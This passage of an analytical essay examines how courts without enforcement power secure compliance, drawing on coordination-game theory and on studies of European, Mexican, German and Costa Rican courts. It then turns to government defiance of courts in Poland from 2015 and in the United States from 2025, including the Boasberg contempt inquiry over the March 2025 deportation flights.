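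B may decide differently if the ruler will be back next year. Suppose A and B agree to defend each other, and the agreement ends the first time either fails to do so. After that, the ruler takes 3 every year from one group or the other at random, so B loses an average of 1.5 a year. Losing 1 now to prevent this is worthwhile for B as long as it gives a loss next year at least 40 per cent of the weight of the same loss today. A ruler who expects both groups to resist will not try to take anything, so the groups usually lose nothing by keeping the agreement.

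But A and B have to agree on what they are defending each other against. If the ruler imposes a special tax on A, A may call it robbery while the ruler calls it an ordinary budget measure. B may privately agree with A but doubt that A will fight, and A may give in because it doubts that B will help.

A public ruling can reduce this doubt. If a court that both groups respect declares the tax unlawful, each group learns that the tax is a violation and that the other group has heard this too. The payoffs in the table don't change, but A's estimate of *p* might rise from 0.2 to 0.6, which is enough for A to resist. Private letters from the judges to each group would do less, because neither group would know that the other had received one.

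In this game, a court can restrain a ruler with what Hamilton called "merely judgment" if others are able to resist and only need to know when. It also helps that the court has the last word, which Brutus feared, because if several bodies gave conflicting answers about the tax, A and B would again have to guess which answer the other was following.

Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the idea to milder penalties ordinary people can impose, such as refusing to cooperate with an offender or thinking less of him. These penalties work only if people share a standard for what deserves punishment. Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply similar reasoning to the administrators who carry out a government's orders. An official who alone refuses an unlawful order will probably lose her job, but if most of her colleagues refuse too, the government can hardly dismiss them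 all. Dragu and Polborn argue that well-publicised human rights laws can help by affecting what each official expects the others to do. In 1861, by contrast, General Cadwalader had little reason to think that other officers would side with Taney against the president.

### A bargain among governments

Governments in a common market face a related problem, because each wants the others to admit its exports but is tempted to protect its own producers. The political scientist Clifford Carrubba argued in 2009 that a court with no enforcement power can gain authority in this situation, because each government wants the others held to the bargain. The governments use the court to find out who has cheated, then punish the cheat themselves, for example by retaliating.

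The court is also useful for judging excuses. Suppose that one country's obedience to a trade rule benefits its partners by 5 and usually harms its own government by 2, but by 8 in a crisis. Over time, all of them do better if they insist on obedience in normal years and excuse a breach in a crisis. But any government that wants to cheat can claim to be in a crisis. If the members trust a court to tell real crises from false ones, they can forgive a breach without encouraging everyone to break the rules.

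Judges in this position can safely rule against a government only when the other members are prepared to punish it. Carrubba thought such courts could become stronger over time. Citizens who benefit from the bargain may come to value the court and punish their own government for ignoring it. This would give the court diffuse support, which it lacked at the start, and it could then rule against a government that the other members would not have punished.

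The European Court of Justice is the main test case. It began work in the 1950s but could not fine member states until 1993. It has since fined several, including Poland. In 2008, Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla studied the briefs that member governments file in cases involving one another, using them to gauge which governments would support a ruling and which would resist it. They found that the court tended to decide for the side with more governments behind it, as Carrubba's theory predicts for a court that still depends on its members.

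Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell disputed this interpretation in 2012, partly because governments so rarely managed to override the court that the threat did not seem credible. Many briefs on one side may also mean that that side has the better legal argument. Even if Carrubba and his colleagues were right, their evidence concerns the judges' caution and reveals little about whether the public later defended the court.

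The bargain between governments is probably only part of the explanation. In *Nature or Nurture?*, Alter and Helfer (2009) compared the European court in Luxembourg with the Andean Tribunal of Justice, a South American court modelled on it. They stress "compliance constituencies", meaning national judges, agency officials and private parties who have their own reasons for wanting governments to respect international rules. A national judge who applies a European ruling gives the Luxembourg court something close to enforcement, because it is harder for her government to ignore its own judges than foreign ones.

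### Press releases in Mexico

Judges can also try to draw attention to their own rulings. In *When Judges Go Public*, Jeffrey Staton examined which of its constitutional decisions the Mexican Supreme Court summarised in press releases for the national media. The justices did not stand for election at the time, so they had no obvious reason to care about publicity. Staton argues, in line with Vanberg's theory, that publicity makes it safer for judges to rule as they think right.

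He analysed the rulings and the press releases together, because justices may decide a case differently if they know they can publicise it. The Court was significantly more likely to publicise a decision that struck down a policy than one that upheld it. It was most likely to publicise decisions against important federal policies, although these were the policies it was least likely to strike down.

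*Decisions, Case Promotion, and Compliance* (Staton 2010) describes a decision that Mexico's Supreme Court issued and publicly promoted in the summer of 2000. The federal government had taken over the debts of several failing banks during the peso crisis of 1994, and the rescue became one of the most controversial policies of the time. The Court's decision resolved the resulting conflict between President Ernesto Zedillo and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of congress. Zedillo was in a poor position to defy the Court because his party had just lost the presidency after 71 years in power.

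Staton's results are consistent with judges using publicity to protect their rulings, but a press office that only wanted to interest reporters would act in much the same way, because journalists care more about a court that strikes down a major federal programme than about one that leaves a minor rule alone. His data on press releases also do not show whether publicity led the government to obey the rulings more often.

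A court cannot count on getting the coverage it wants. In Germany, Engst and colleagues found that newspapers were less likely to report a decision when the court's press release was easy to read, the opposite of what they had expected. After three prominent cases at the Mexican Supreme Court in September 2022, the IACL-AIDC Blog (2022), a site for constitutional lawyers, warned that courts can become "their own worst enemy" if they communicate badly.

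### Public hearings in Germany

Vanberg had used oral hearings at the German constitutional court as a sign that the public was watching a case. Krehbiel (2016), in *Institutions and the Performance of Liberal Democracy*, asked when the judges choose to hold one. Like 27 of the 40 high courts he surveyed, the German court has wide discretion over whether to hold a hearing and can decide most cases on paper. In the 613 cases he studied from 1983 to 2013, all of which gave the judges a choice, they held a hearing in only 18 per cent.

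He first checked whether hearings attract attention, using news articles about 231 cases decided from 2000 to 2013. Before the court announced its hearings, the cases that would get one had received no clearly greater coverage than the others. After the decision, they received about 90 per cent more. This is some evidence that hearings create publicity rather than follow it. However, the average case had received only 0.27 articles before the announcement, too few to show much about how newsworthy it already was.

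Krehbiel assumed that judges had reason to fear evasion if the government had filed a brief defending its law, since a government that does so presumably wants to keep the policy. The estimated chance of a hearing was 17 per cent with such a brief and 6 per cent without one. This difference remained after he accounted for the total number of briefs in the case, a rough measure of its prominence. His other main estimates concern the cases in which the government had defended its law.

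| Outcome when the government defended its law | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Hearing in a case on a simple subject | 25% |
| Hearing in a case on a complex subject | 12% |
| Hearing on a citizen's complaint | 24% |
| Hearing in another type of case | 11% |
| Law struck down after a hearing | 58% |
| Law struck down without a hearing | 35% |

The judges seem to hold hearings in cases where publicity is most likely to help. Voters can follow a dispute over abortion more easily than one over the taxation of civil servants, and they can sympathise with a citizen with a grievance.

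Krehbiel goes further and concludes that hearings are linked to government defeats only when the government has defended its law. His data do not support this. Governments left their laws undefended in just 127 cases, and the court held hearings in only a handful of those. The raw association between hearings and defeats was stronger in the undefended cases than in the defended ones, but there were too few cases for it to be statistically reliable. Judges may also hold hearings when they already suspect that a law is unconstitutional, and critics could raise the same objection to Vanberg's evidence.

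The dissertation also examines when courts rule against governments. Voters pay more attention to politics before an election, so a court that fears evasion should prefer to rule against the government then. Krehbiel found that the German court was more likely to strike down laws just before a national election, but only if the government had defended the law and the election came at the end of a normal term. The restriction to normal terms makes the result more convincing, because judges cannot plan around an early election that nobody expects.

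Like Staton's findings on press releases, these findings show how judges behave when they expect trouble. Krehbiel did not measure whether governments were more likely to obey a ruling that followed a hearing.

### Costa Rica's compliance figures

The best evidence on obedience to court orders comes from Costa Rica. The constitutional chamber of its Supreme Court, known as Sala IV, handles a huge number of routine claims for public services, most of which never reach the newspapers. In November 2006, Eduardo Vargas, who uses a wheelchair, sued for access ramps in the country's museums. The chamber ruled for him the following March and warned the culture minister that she could go to jail if she disobeyed. Nearly four years later, most of the ramps had not been built, and Vargas told The Tico Times that he had "lost faith" (*Sala IV rulings not being enforced*, 2011).

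The chamber had begun to track whether officials obeyed its orders, with help from a research organisation called State of the Nation, and announced this at a press conference. In *A public strategy for compliance monitoring*, Gauri, Staton and Vargas Cullell used the announcement as a natural experiment, comparing orders the chamber issued shortly before it with orders issued shortly after. The two sets of cases should have been much alike, so a sudden change in how fast officials obeyed probably came from the announcement.

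In *A Monitoring Mechanism for Constitutional Decisions in Costa Rica*, a conference paper on the same research, Staton reports that officials carried out the later orders roughly two months sooner. The comparison may understate the effect, because officials who had received an order shortly before the press conference could also hear about the monitoring, and some may have acted faster as a result.

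This is stronger evidence than the studies of Mexico and Germany provide, because it measures what officials did. It is also a little surprising, since few voters will ever notice whether a ministry obeyed an order about one person's benefits. Publicity may have influenced officials directly, because no minister wants to top a list of offenders. But officials may also have feared punishment. Costa Rican law allows up to two years in prison for disobeying the chamber, and its president, Ana Virginia Calzada, told The Tico Times that it had frozen the budgets of a few municipalities until they complied. A court without these powers might therefore gain less from monitoring. One of the researchers, Vargas Cullell, was also deputy director of State of the Nation, the organisation that had helped set up the monitoring.

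The chamber published embarrassing figures. From October 2009 to October 2010, public bodies had carried out 931 of 2,355 rulings, or 39.5 per cent. The education ministry, the worst offender, had carried out 198 of 1,868, or 10.6 per cent. These totals, as The Tico Times gives them, are inconsistent, because they would mean that the other public bodies had carried out 733 of only 487 rulings. Calzada said that compliance was high apart from the education ministry, where one decision could affect many workers and produce many lawsuits.

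Whatever the true compliance rate, publishing the figures was risky because officials who had assumed that everyone else obeyed the chamber could now read that most bodies did not. In Weingast's game, a ruling raises A's estimate of *p* because both groups hear it, and well-publicised disobedience can lower the estimate for the same reason. The two-month improvement suggests that the warning outweighed this risk at first, but the study compares orders from a short period and cannot show how officials respond after several years of poor figures without consequences.

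Monitoring is also expensive. The Tico Times reported that the chamber had no money to hire staff to follow up its rulings, and Calzada said it relied on citizens to report what happened in their cases. Many of them, like Vargas, had given up. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against governments in the Americas, has built a more elaborate system. *Oversight Hearings, Stakeholder Engagement, and Compliance* (2024) describes how the court monitors governments after a judgment and treats their compliance as part of its purpose.

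### Clear orders and vague ones

Nobody can monitor compliance with an order without knowing what it requires. In 1980, the German constitutional court ruled that the tax treatment of civil servants' pensions violated the constitution's guarantee of equality. The government set up a committee, said that the subject was complicated, and passed no new law. After about twelve years, some civil servants complained to the court again. The judges dismissed the complaint, saying that the delay was not unreasonable. Krehbiel counts this as successful evasion, but without a firm deadline, it was hard to say in which year the government had begun to disobey.

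Sternberg's *No Public, No Power?* (2019) argues that how precise a court's orders should be depends on how much support the court has. A precise order with dates makes a breach easy to see, which a popular court can use to put pressure on a government. But if the government ignores the order anyway, the court is visibly defeated, so an unpopular court may prefer a vague order that lets everyone pretend the government has complied.

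Sternberg compared the German court with the less popular French Constitutional Council. He used software to measure how vague their decisions were, partly by counting words that express uncertainty, and found that judges adapt their wording to the risk of noncompliance and to their court's standing. The comparison covers only two courts, which differ in more than popularity. The French council traditionally reviews laws before they take effect and writes much shorter decisions, so word counts may not be comparable.

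He also ran survey experiments in which he told some people that their country's constitutional court had approved or rejected a school security law. A court's opinion could make a policy more acceptable, but only if people regarded the court as legitimate. In Weingast's game, a ruling coordinates people only if they pay attention to the court, so a court that most people distrust gives A no reason to expect help from B, however much it publishes.

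Germany's court is in a much better position. One member of the Bundestag told Vanberg that a serious confrontation with the court would start a public discussion in which "one could easily get a bloody nose". Judges elsewhere can copy the German court's hearings fairly easily, but they would need many years to build the same trust.

### When B is on the ruler's side

Even a clear ruling from a trusted court will not unite two groups against a ruler if one of them gains from the violation. If the ruler takes 3 from A every year and gives 1 of it to B, B has 9 a year but would have only 8 if it defended A, so concern for the future no longer gives B a reason to help. Weingast calls such differences between groups "asymmetries" and thinks citizens have great difficulty resolving them on their own.

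Georgia in 1832 was close to this situation. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Worcester* was public and quite clear about Cherokee rights, but the Georgians who might have objected to the state's defiance stood to receive Cherokee land. In Bavaria, the majority gained nothing material from the crosses in classrooms, but many people did not accept that a cross on the wall violated anyone's rights, and the ruling did not persuade them.

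*Brown* suggests that a group can change its mind, though perhaps not because of the ruling. White Northerners were in B's position in 1954. For years after the Court declared segregation unconstitutional, most of them did little to help Black Southerners. On Klarman's account, televised violence turned them against the South about nine years after *Brown*.

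## Governments that defied their courts: Poland from 2015, the United States from 2025

In 2016, Poland's government overcame its Constitutional Tribunal without using force, by ceasing to publish the judgments it disliked. The Polish constitution makes the Tribunal's judgments final and binding on everyone, but they take effect on the day they appear in the official journal, which the prime minister's office publishes.

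### Judgments that nobody printed

The dispute began in October 2015, when the Civic Platform party, in its last weeks in control of parliament, elected five judges to the fifteen-member Tribunal. Three of the seats came free before the new parliament met, and the other two in December. Law and Justice then won the election. President Andrzej Duda, from the same party, refused to swear in any of the five, and in early December the new parliament elected five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of them on the night of 2 December. The next day the Tribunal held that Civic Platform had validly filled the first three seats but not the other two. Duda still refused to swear in the three validly elected judges.

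Later that month Law and Justice rewrote the Tribunal's procedure. Thirteen judges now had to sit in important cases, two-thirds of them had to agree before they could strike down a law, and they had to take cases in order of arrival. The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, would not let the judges in the three disputed seats hear cases, so he had only twelve, too few under the new law to rule on whether that law was constitutional. The twelve judges relied on the constitution instead and struck the law down on 9 March 2016. Prime Minister Beata Szydło refused to publish the ruling, and her government argued that it was not a judgment because the judges had ignored the statute.

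The Polish government openly defied the Tribunal by not publishing its judgments, and gave a legal excuse for doing so. The Tribunal had some of the support that courts need, according to theories of coordination. The judges of the Supreme Court resolved that unpublished judgments still counted, several city councils promised to respect them, and large crowds marched in Warsaw. In August the government published 21 of the year's judgments but left out those about the Tribunal itself.

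The government then only had to wait for Rzepliński's term to end in December 2016, when judges chosen by Law and Justice took over the Tribunal. In 2018 the government published the missing judgments with a note that the Tribunal had issued them unlawfully. The legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski, in *Poland's Constitutional Breakdown* (2019), describes how the Tribunal first checked the parliamentary majority, was then paralysed by it, and later actively helped it.

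Donald Tusk's coalition replaced Law and Justice in December 2023 and continued its practice of refusing to publish some court rulings. The following March, it stopped publishing the Tribunal's judgments on the ground that improperly appointed judges sat there. Tusk's supporters have a better argument than Szydło had, since the Tribunal had ruled in 2015 on who was entitled to three of those seats. But a future government of any party now has two precedents for refusing to publish.

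### What the European fines bought

The European Court of Justice could fine Poland for disobeying its orders. Law and Justice had set up a Disciplinary Chamber in Poland's Supreme Court with power to suspend judges and lift their immunity from prosecution. In July 2021 the European court ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work. Poland did not fully comply, and on 27 October the court's vice-president fined it €1 million a day.

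Poland refused to pay the penalty, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, deducted it from EU funds due to Warsaw. No Polish official had to cooperate with the deduction, whereas an American judge who fines a federal agency needs somebody in the government to hand over the money. The penalty came to roughly €550 million over about nineteen months, with the rate halved in April 2023.

Parliament abolished the Disciplinary Chamber in July 2022, and some suspended judges went back to work. But a new chamber took over disciplinary cases, and the court's vice-president did not think the changes went far enough to end the penalty. The penalty ran until the court gave its final judgment in June 2023. The judges whom Law and Justice had put on the Constitutional Tribunal kept their seats, since the penalty did not concern them.

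Even the partial success may owe more to pandemic recovery money than to the fine. The Commission was withholding about €35 billion in grants and loans, and in June 2022 it made payment depend on changes to the disciplinary system. At €1 million a day, the fine would have taken almost a century to reach that sum, so the government had far more reason to consider the recovery money when it decided that summer whether to keep the chamber.

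The case of the Turów coal mine shows that collecting a penalty from a government is different from changing what it does. In September 2021 the EU Court of Justice fined Poland €500,000 a day for continuing to dig near the Czech border after an order to stop. The Commission deducted about €68 million from Poland's EU funds, but the mine kept operating. The fine ended because Poland and the Czech Republic settled their dispute in February 2022. A government will pay, or let the money be deducted, as long as it values the forbidden policy more than the money.

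### How contempt works

American judges have no Commission to collect for them. Their main weapon is contempt, and it comes in two forms.

Civil contempt is meant to make somebody obey. A judge might fine an official for each day she withholds a document, or jail her until she produces it, and the penalty ends when she complies. Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened, so complying late does not automatically end the matter. In *J.G.G., et al. v. Donald J. Trump, et al* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that a prosecutor pursuing criminal contempt must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the order was clear and reasonably specific, that the defendant violated it, and that the violation was wilful, which includes reckless disregard.

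A legal error in a court order usually does not excuse disobeying it. A person who thinks a judge has made a mistake must ask that judge or a higher court to undo the order, and must obey it in the meantime. Boasberg noted two narrow exceptions, for orders that are transparently invalid and for cases where nobody could have got a review in time.

Before starting a criminal contempt case, judges normally give the offender a chance to make amends. If that fails, the judge identifies who was responsible and asks the Justice Department to prosecute. If the department declines, as it may when the offender is a government official, federal rules let the judge appoint a private lawyer instead. But the president can pardon criminal contempt, as Donald Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff convicted of disobeying an order about immigration patrols. Lawyers generally think a pardon cannot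 lift civil contempt, because jailing someone until they comply is not punishment for a crime.

Marshals would have to make any arrest. By statute they must carry out federal court orders, but they answer to the attorney general. If they refused, a judge could try appointing someone else, because the civil rules allow "a person specially appointed" to serve a court's process. In 1861, the marshal Taney sent to Fort McHenry was refused entry at the gate, and nobody knows what would happen if a court's appointee arrived at a department guarded by armed federal officers.

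The law professor Nicholas Parrillo reviewed thousands of opinions, briefs and case files for *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), a study of what happens when U.S. federal agencies disobey court orders. He found that judges had been willing to declare agencies in contempt, but that penalties almost never followed because either the trial judge held back or an appeals court stepped in. Parrillo nevertheless thought contempt findings had some deterrent effect, because agency officials and their lawyers considered them shameful.

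If he was right, holding the government in contempt had worked mostly by publicly disgracing officials. That can be effective while officials care what judges and other lawyers think of them, but it gives a court much less power over officials whose superiors think better of them for clashing with judges.

### The flights of 15 March 2025

On Friday 14 March 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a war or invasion. It declared that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States. Officials began loading Venezuelans onto planes in Texas before they published it. Five of them, who all denied belonging to the gang, had sued in Washington at 1.12 on Saturday morning, and the case went to Judge Boasberg.

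| Time, 15 March | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9.40 a.m. | Boasberg forbids the removal of the five men for 14 days |
| 3.53 p.m. | The White House publishes the proclamation |
| 5.00 p.m. | Hearing begins; the government's lawyer does not know of any planned flights |
| 5.22 p.m. | Boasberg adjourns so that the lawyer can find out |
| About 5.25 and 5.45 p.m. | Two planes take off |
| About 6.45 p.m. | Boasberg orders from the bench that people on the planes be returned |
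| 7.25 p.m. | He issues a written order against "removing" members of the group |
| 7.37 and 8.10 p.m. | The planes land in Honduras |
| After midnight | They land in El Salvador, and most passengers go to prison |

In his spoken order, Boasberg told the government's lawyer that people on any plane in the air "need to be returned to the United States" and let the government decide how. Forty minutes later he issued a shorter written order, which referred to the hearing but not to planes. The next morning El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, posted "Oopsie... Too late" above a headline about the order, and the American secretary of state shared the post.

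The administration argued that it had obeyed the order. The written order prohibited "removing" people, which the administration interpreted as taking them out of the country, and it said both planes had left American airspace before Boasberg spoke. It described the passengers' transfer in El Salvador as a handover between governments, which the order did not mention. The government's lawyers also argued that the spoken command did not bind them on its own and that judges had no right to direct a counterterrorism operation abroad.

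Boasberg had good reasons to find this unconvincing. The lawyer at the hearing had understood the spoken order and passed it on. Nobody asked the judge's office what it meant, although the lawyers had been emailing the office all day and it had answered one question in nine minutes. Two passengers also swore that officials flew nine people back after El Salvador refused to accept women and Central Americans, which suggests that officials could have returned the others too.

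On 7 April the Supreme Court cancelled Boasberg's order because the men should have sued where they were held, in Texas, using habeas corpus. All nine justices agreed, however, that the government must give people notice and a chance to go to court before deporting them under the act. Nine days later Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt. He offered to drop the matter if the government took back custody of the men so that they could challenge their removal. They would not have had to return to the United States.

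### Eighteen months of appeals

The government asked the federal appeals court in Washington to stop Boasberg. Nobody can normally appeal in a criminal contempt case until after a conviction, so the government sought mandamus, the kind of extraordinary order Marbury had wanted against Madison. In August 2025 two of the three judges granted it and cancelled Boasberg's finding, for different reasons. Judge Gregory Katsas thought Boasberg's order had been too unclear to support a conviction. Judge Neomi Rao objected that Boasberg was using the threat of prosecution to make the government comply with an order that no longer existed, but she did not forbid him to continue.

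The court's eleven active judges then voted eight to three against rehearing the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025). But six of the eleven thought Boasberg had made no error, according to the statements published in the D.C. Circuit's *J.G.G., et al. v. Donald J. Trump, et al* (2025). Three of those six voted against a rehearing only because they believed that the August ruling had no further practical effect and that Boasberg could carry on. By then El Salvador had released the men to Venezuela after about four months.

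Boasberg continued his contempt inquiry. The government named Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, as the official who had decided to hand over the passengers, and supplied statements from her and from lawyers who had advised her. Boasberg wanted more evidence and ordered two government lawyers to testify. One of them, Erez Reuveni, had since left the government and become a whistleblower. He alleged that Emil Bove, a senior Justice Department official whom Trump later made an appeals judge, had told government lawyers to ignore court rulings on the deportations. Bloomberg Law's *Boasberg Contempt Hearing for Noem Found on Appeal to Be 'Abuse'* reports that Bove denied the allegation.

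The testimony never took place. In April 2026 a three-judge panel ended the inquiry by two votes to one. Judge Rao (2026), in *In re: Donald J. Trump*, wrote for the majority that an order that did not mention custody could not support a prosecution over a transfer of custody. She added that the government had already named the responsible official, which was all Boasberg had once said he needed, and that questioning its lawyers would expose high-level national security discussions. Judge Michelle Childs, dissenting, replied that investigating whether the facts supported a contempt charge was not an attack on the executive.

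Rao's point about clarity is the strongest argument for the administration. Criminal punishment ought to require a plain command, and Boasberg could have prevented the dispute by putting in writing what he had just said. But he was drafting in a hurry because planes were taking off during his hearing. If judges must foresee every step of an operation that officials are hiding from them, officials gain by moving fast and saying little. In *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, the law professor Marty Lederman (2026) goes further, accusing senior officials of plotting to disable judicial review and the panel of effectively condoning it.

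The full court cancelled the April ruling on 22 June and agreed to hear the case itself (Eakin, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*, 2026). It heard three hours of argument on 29 September. The Associated Press described many of the judges as deeply sceptical of the government (*Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation flights*, 2026). Brett Shumate, for the Justice Department, argued that investigating crimes is a prosecutor's job and that the government had complied with the order anyway. Judge Cornelia Pillard said the case was really about whether courts "are at the mercy of the executive". The judges gave no sign of when they would rule.

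Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* reports that Shumate suggested Boasberg refer Noem for contempt and move on. This conceded rather little on the administration's part. A referral would go first to the Justice Department, which maintains that nobody violated the order. If the department declined to prosecute, Boasberg could appoint a private lawyer, who would have to prove a wilful violation without the testimony the government was trying to prevent. The president could also pardon Noem at any point.

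By the time of the hearing, more than eighteen months after the flights, Boasberg had not yet referred anyone for prosecution. Trump had called for his impeachment, a call Chief Justice John Roberts publicly rejected, and the Justice Department had filed a misconduct complaint against him. In a separate order in February 2026, Boasberg told the government to facilitate the return of some of the deported men who were still challenging its actions. The government appealed that order too, CBS News reported. In September, two of the judges hearing the appeal disagreed openly during the argument, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans*.

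### Abrego Garcia and E.L.A.

A third plane left Texas that Saturday evening, after the written order. The government said it carried only people being deported under ordinary immigration law. One of them was Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran living in Maryland. Balls & Strikes' *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders* (2026) reports that he had fled gang violence at 16, and that in 2019 an immigration judge barred the government from sending him to El Salvador because he would probably face persecution there. The government admitted in court that deporting him was an error.

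In April 2025 Judge Paula Xinis ordered the government to bring Kilmar Abrego Garcia back from El Salvador. The Supreme Court, with no noted dissent, agreed that the government had to "facilitate" his release but asked her to clarify how far she could go in directing foreign policy. For two months officials said that El Salvador would have to decide. In June they flew him back to face charges of smuggling migrants, which let them return him without appearing to give in.

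Xinis went on to order Abrego Garcia's return to Maryland after his release in the Tennessee criminal case, to preserve her court's jurisdiction (*Kilmar Armando Abrego Garcia, et al. v. Kristi Noem, et al*, U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland). He later petitioned for release from immigration custody (*Kilmar Armando Abrego Garcia v. Kristi Noem, et al*, FindLaw). In February 2026 she barred the immigration service from detaining him again while his criminal case continued, because the service had shown no realistic prospect of sending him to a third country (*Judge blocks ICE re-detention of Abrego Garcia ahead of hearing*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

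Abrego Garcia got more from the courts than the men on the other two planes did. He also had a lawsuit under his own name, national press coverage and a government admission of error. A contempt inquiry into how officials had treated Xinis's first orders was still open. Talking Points Memo's *Abrego Garcia's 'Literal Double Bind'* describes a hearing at which a government lawyer conceded that a recent filing was wrong, and Xinis demanded to know who had written it.

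The contempt finding of 25 September 2026 came from a different Maryland case. In 2019 young asylum seekers who had arrived as unaccompanied children sued over their right to have their claims heard. A later settlement bars the government from deporting them before deciding those claims. On 6 August 2026 Judge Stephanie Gallagher, a Trump appointee, held the immigration service in civil contempt for deporting more than 50 of them. Foretek (2026), in *DHS, ICE Held In Contempt Over Asylum-Seeker Deportations*, reports that she gave the government no credit for then trying to bring some of them back, agreeing with their lawyers that good faith after a violation "does not undo the violation".

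The next day one of them, a 19-year-old known in court as E.L.A., boarded a plane back to the United States. He surrendered to immigration authorities, spent weeks in detention, and was deported to El Salvador again. Officials learned of this from an email from the young people's lawyers, according to Lotz (2026), in *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*. The officials blamed "communication errors". Gallagher found that the government had violated three orders, from November 2024, April 2025 and July 2026. She ordered it to bring him back, return his property and let him stay in the country until officials decided his asylum claim or the settlement expired.

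The government says nobody decided to defy Gallagher when it deported E.L.A. a second time. If that is true, the deportation was not open defiance, and it was hardly evasion either, since evasion takes some planning. An agency that deports people quickly without checking their names against a judge's list will break orders even if nobody means to. Theories of compliance assume that a government weighs whether to obey. They apply less well to a government that has not arranged to find out what it is forbidden to do, though neglecting to find out can itself be a choice.

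Neither Lotz nor ABC News' *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker* (2026) mentions a fine. If there was none, the finding fits Parrillo's pattern of contempt without a penalty. The first finding, on 6 August, had protected E.L.A. for less than a month.

### Counting disobedience

Individual cases cannot show how common disobedience is, and the available counts measure different things.

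*The Washington Post* examined lawsuits against the administration in July 2025 and counted accusations. In January 2026, Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota and a former clerk to the conservative justice Antonin Scalia, attached to an order a list of rulings that the immigration service had violated in his district that month. In New Jersey, the Justice Department reviewed immigration cases filed since early December 2025 after a judge demanded an accounting, and described the violations as unintentional. ABC News took its figure for Gallagher's case from court documents.

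| Source | What it counts | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post*, July 2025 | Lawsuits with an accusation of defying or frustrating the court | 57 | 165 lawsuits with a ruling against the administration |
| Schiltz, January 2026 | Orders violated in Minnesota | 96, in 74 cases | No total given |
| Justice Department, February 2026 | Violations it admitted in New Jersey | More than 50 | 547 cases |
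| ABC News, September 2026 | People deported despite possible protection by the settlement | At least 107, of whom 54 were confirmed members of the group | No total given |

The *Post*'s figure is about 35 per cent and New Jersey's is about 9 per cent. The difference is not evidence of improvement, because the *Post*'s figure includes accusations that a judge might reject, while New Jersey's includes only violations that the accused party admitted. Many of the New Jersey violations were missed deadlines or transfers of detainees to another state, which can still matter a great deal to the detainee.

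Judges do reject some accusations of defiance. In July 2026 lawyers for unaccompanied Guatemalan children told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the government was violating an order not to send the children out of the country. Judge Timothy Kelly refused to start contempt proceedings (*L.G.M.L. et al. v. Markwayne Mullin et al*, 2026).

*The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 4th edition, 2026), published by the legal site Just Security, focuses on how judges have reacted. Courts traditionally presume that officials have acted properly and told the truth unless there is reason to think otherwise. The study collects cases that have given judges grounds to withdraw that presumption since January 2025. It covers other conduct besides disobeying orders, so its total is not a count of disobedience. It does document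 one consequence of disobedience, which is that a government whose word judges no longer accept has to prove, in every later case, things it could once simply assert.

All these counts leave out quiet compliance, which doesn't lead to hearings or news coverage. Immigration cases also dominate the counts. Thousands of detainees have sued separately, and officials can make a case harder to pursue by moving a detainee overnight.

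### Orders the administration obeyed

The administration obeyed at least one order on 15 March. After Boasberg ruled that morning, officials took several of the five men named in the order off planes that were about to leave. That evening they disregarded his broader order. The morning order covered only five people and reached officials while the planes were on the ground, whereas obeying the evening order would have meant undoing an operation that had taken weeks to prepare. The government also maintains that it sent no further flights under the proclamation after the written order.

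Trump also gave way on the use of troops, the power Hamilton called the sword. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area over the objections of Illinois. About a week later he announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, though he said it might come back.

The most expensive example is the tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the law did not authorise tariffs. Two of Trump's three appointees were in the majority. Trump attacked the justices bitterly but ordered officials to stop collecting the tariffs.

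The same day, Trump announced a new worldwide tariff of 10 per cent under a 1974 trade law. The law permits tariffs of up to 15 per cent when the country has a serious balance-of-payments problem, but they expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them. The Justice Department had earlier told the courts that the law had no obvious application to the trade deficits Trump was worried about, which makes his reliance on it look opportunistic.

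This resembles what Congress did in 1919, when it taxed child labour after the Supreme Court had struck down its ban. But in the tariff case, the Court ruled only that one statute did not let the president impose tariffs, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent pointed out that several others might. Using another statute complies with the ruling if that statute applies, but is evasion if it plainly does not. Even if this was evasion, the ruling ended Trump's ability to set whatever rate he liked, on any country, for any length of time. A tariff that needs a vote in Congress after five months is also a weaker threat in a negotiation.

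### What voters say about obedience

Most Americans say that presidents must obey courts. In a Pew Research Center survey of April 2025, 78 per cent said that the administration would have to stop an action if a federal court ruled it illegal, and 88 per cent said the same of a Supreme Court ruling. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken the week after the deportation flights, 82 per cent said that the president should obey federal courts even when he did not want to.

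The same Reuters/Ipsos poll asked about the flights. Among Republicans, 76 per cent agreed that the administration should keep deporting people it considered a risk "despite the court order", compared with 8 per cent of Democrats. Most Republicans in the poll evidently held this view while also supporting obedience to courts in general, so many people who support obedience in general would not punish disobedience in this case. The answers about the flights are the useful ones for an official deciding what to do about a planeload of alleged gang members. Both polls date from the first months of the conflict, and opinions may have shifted as the cases accumulated.

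### How Dahl and Vanberg fare

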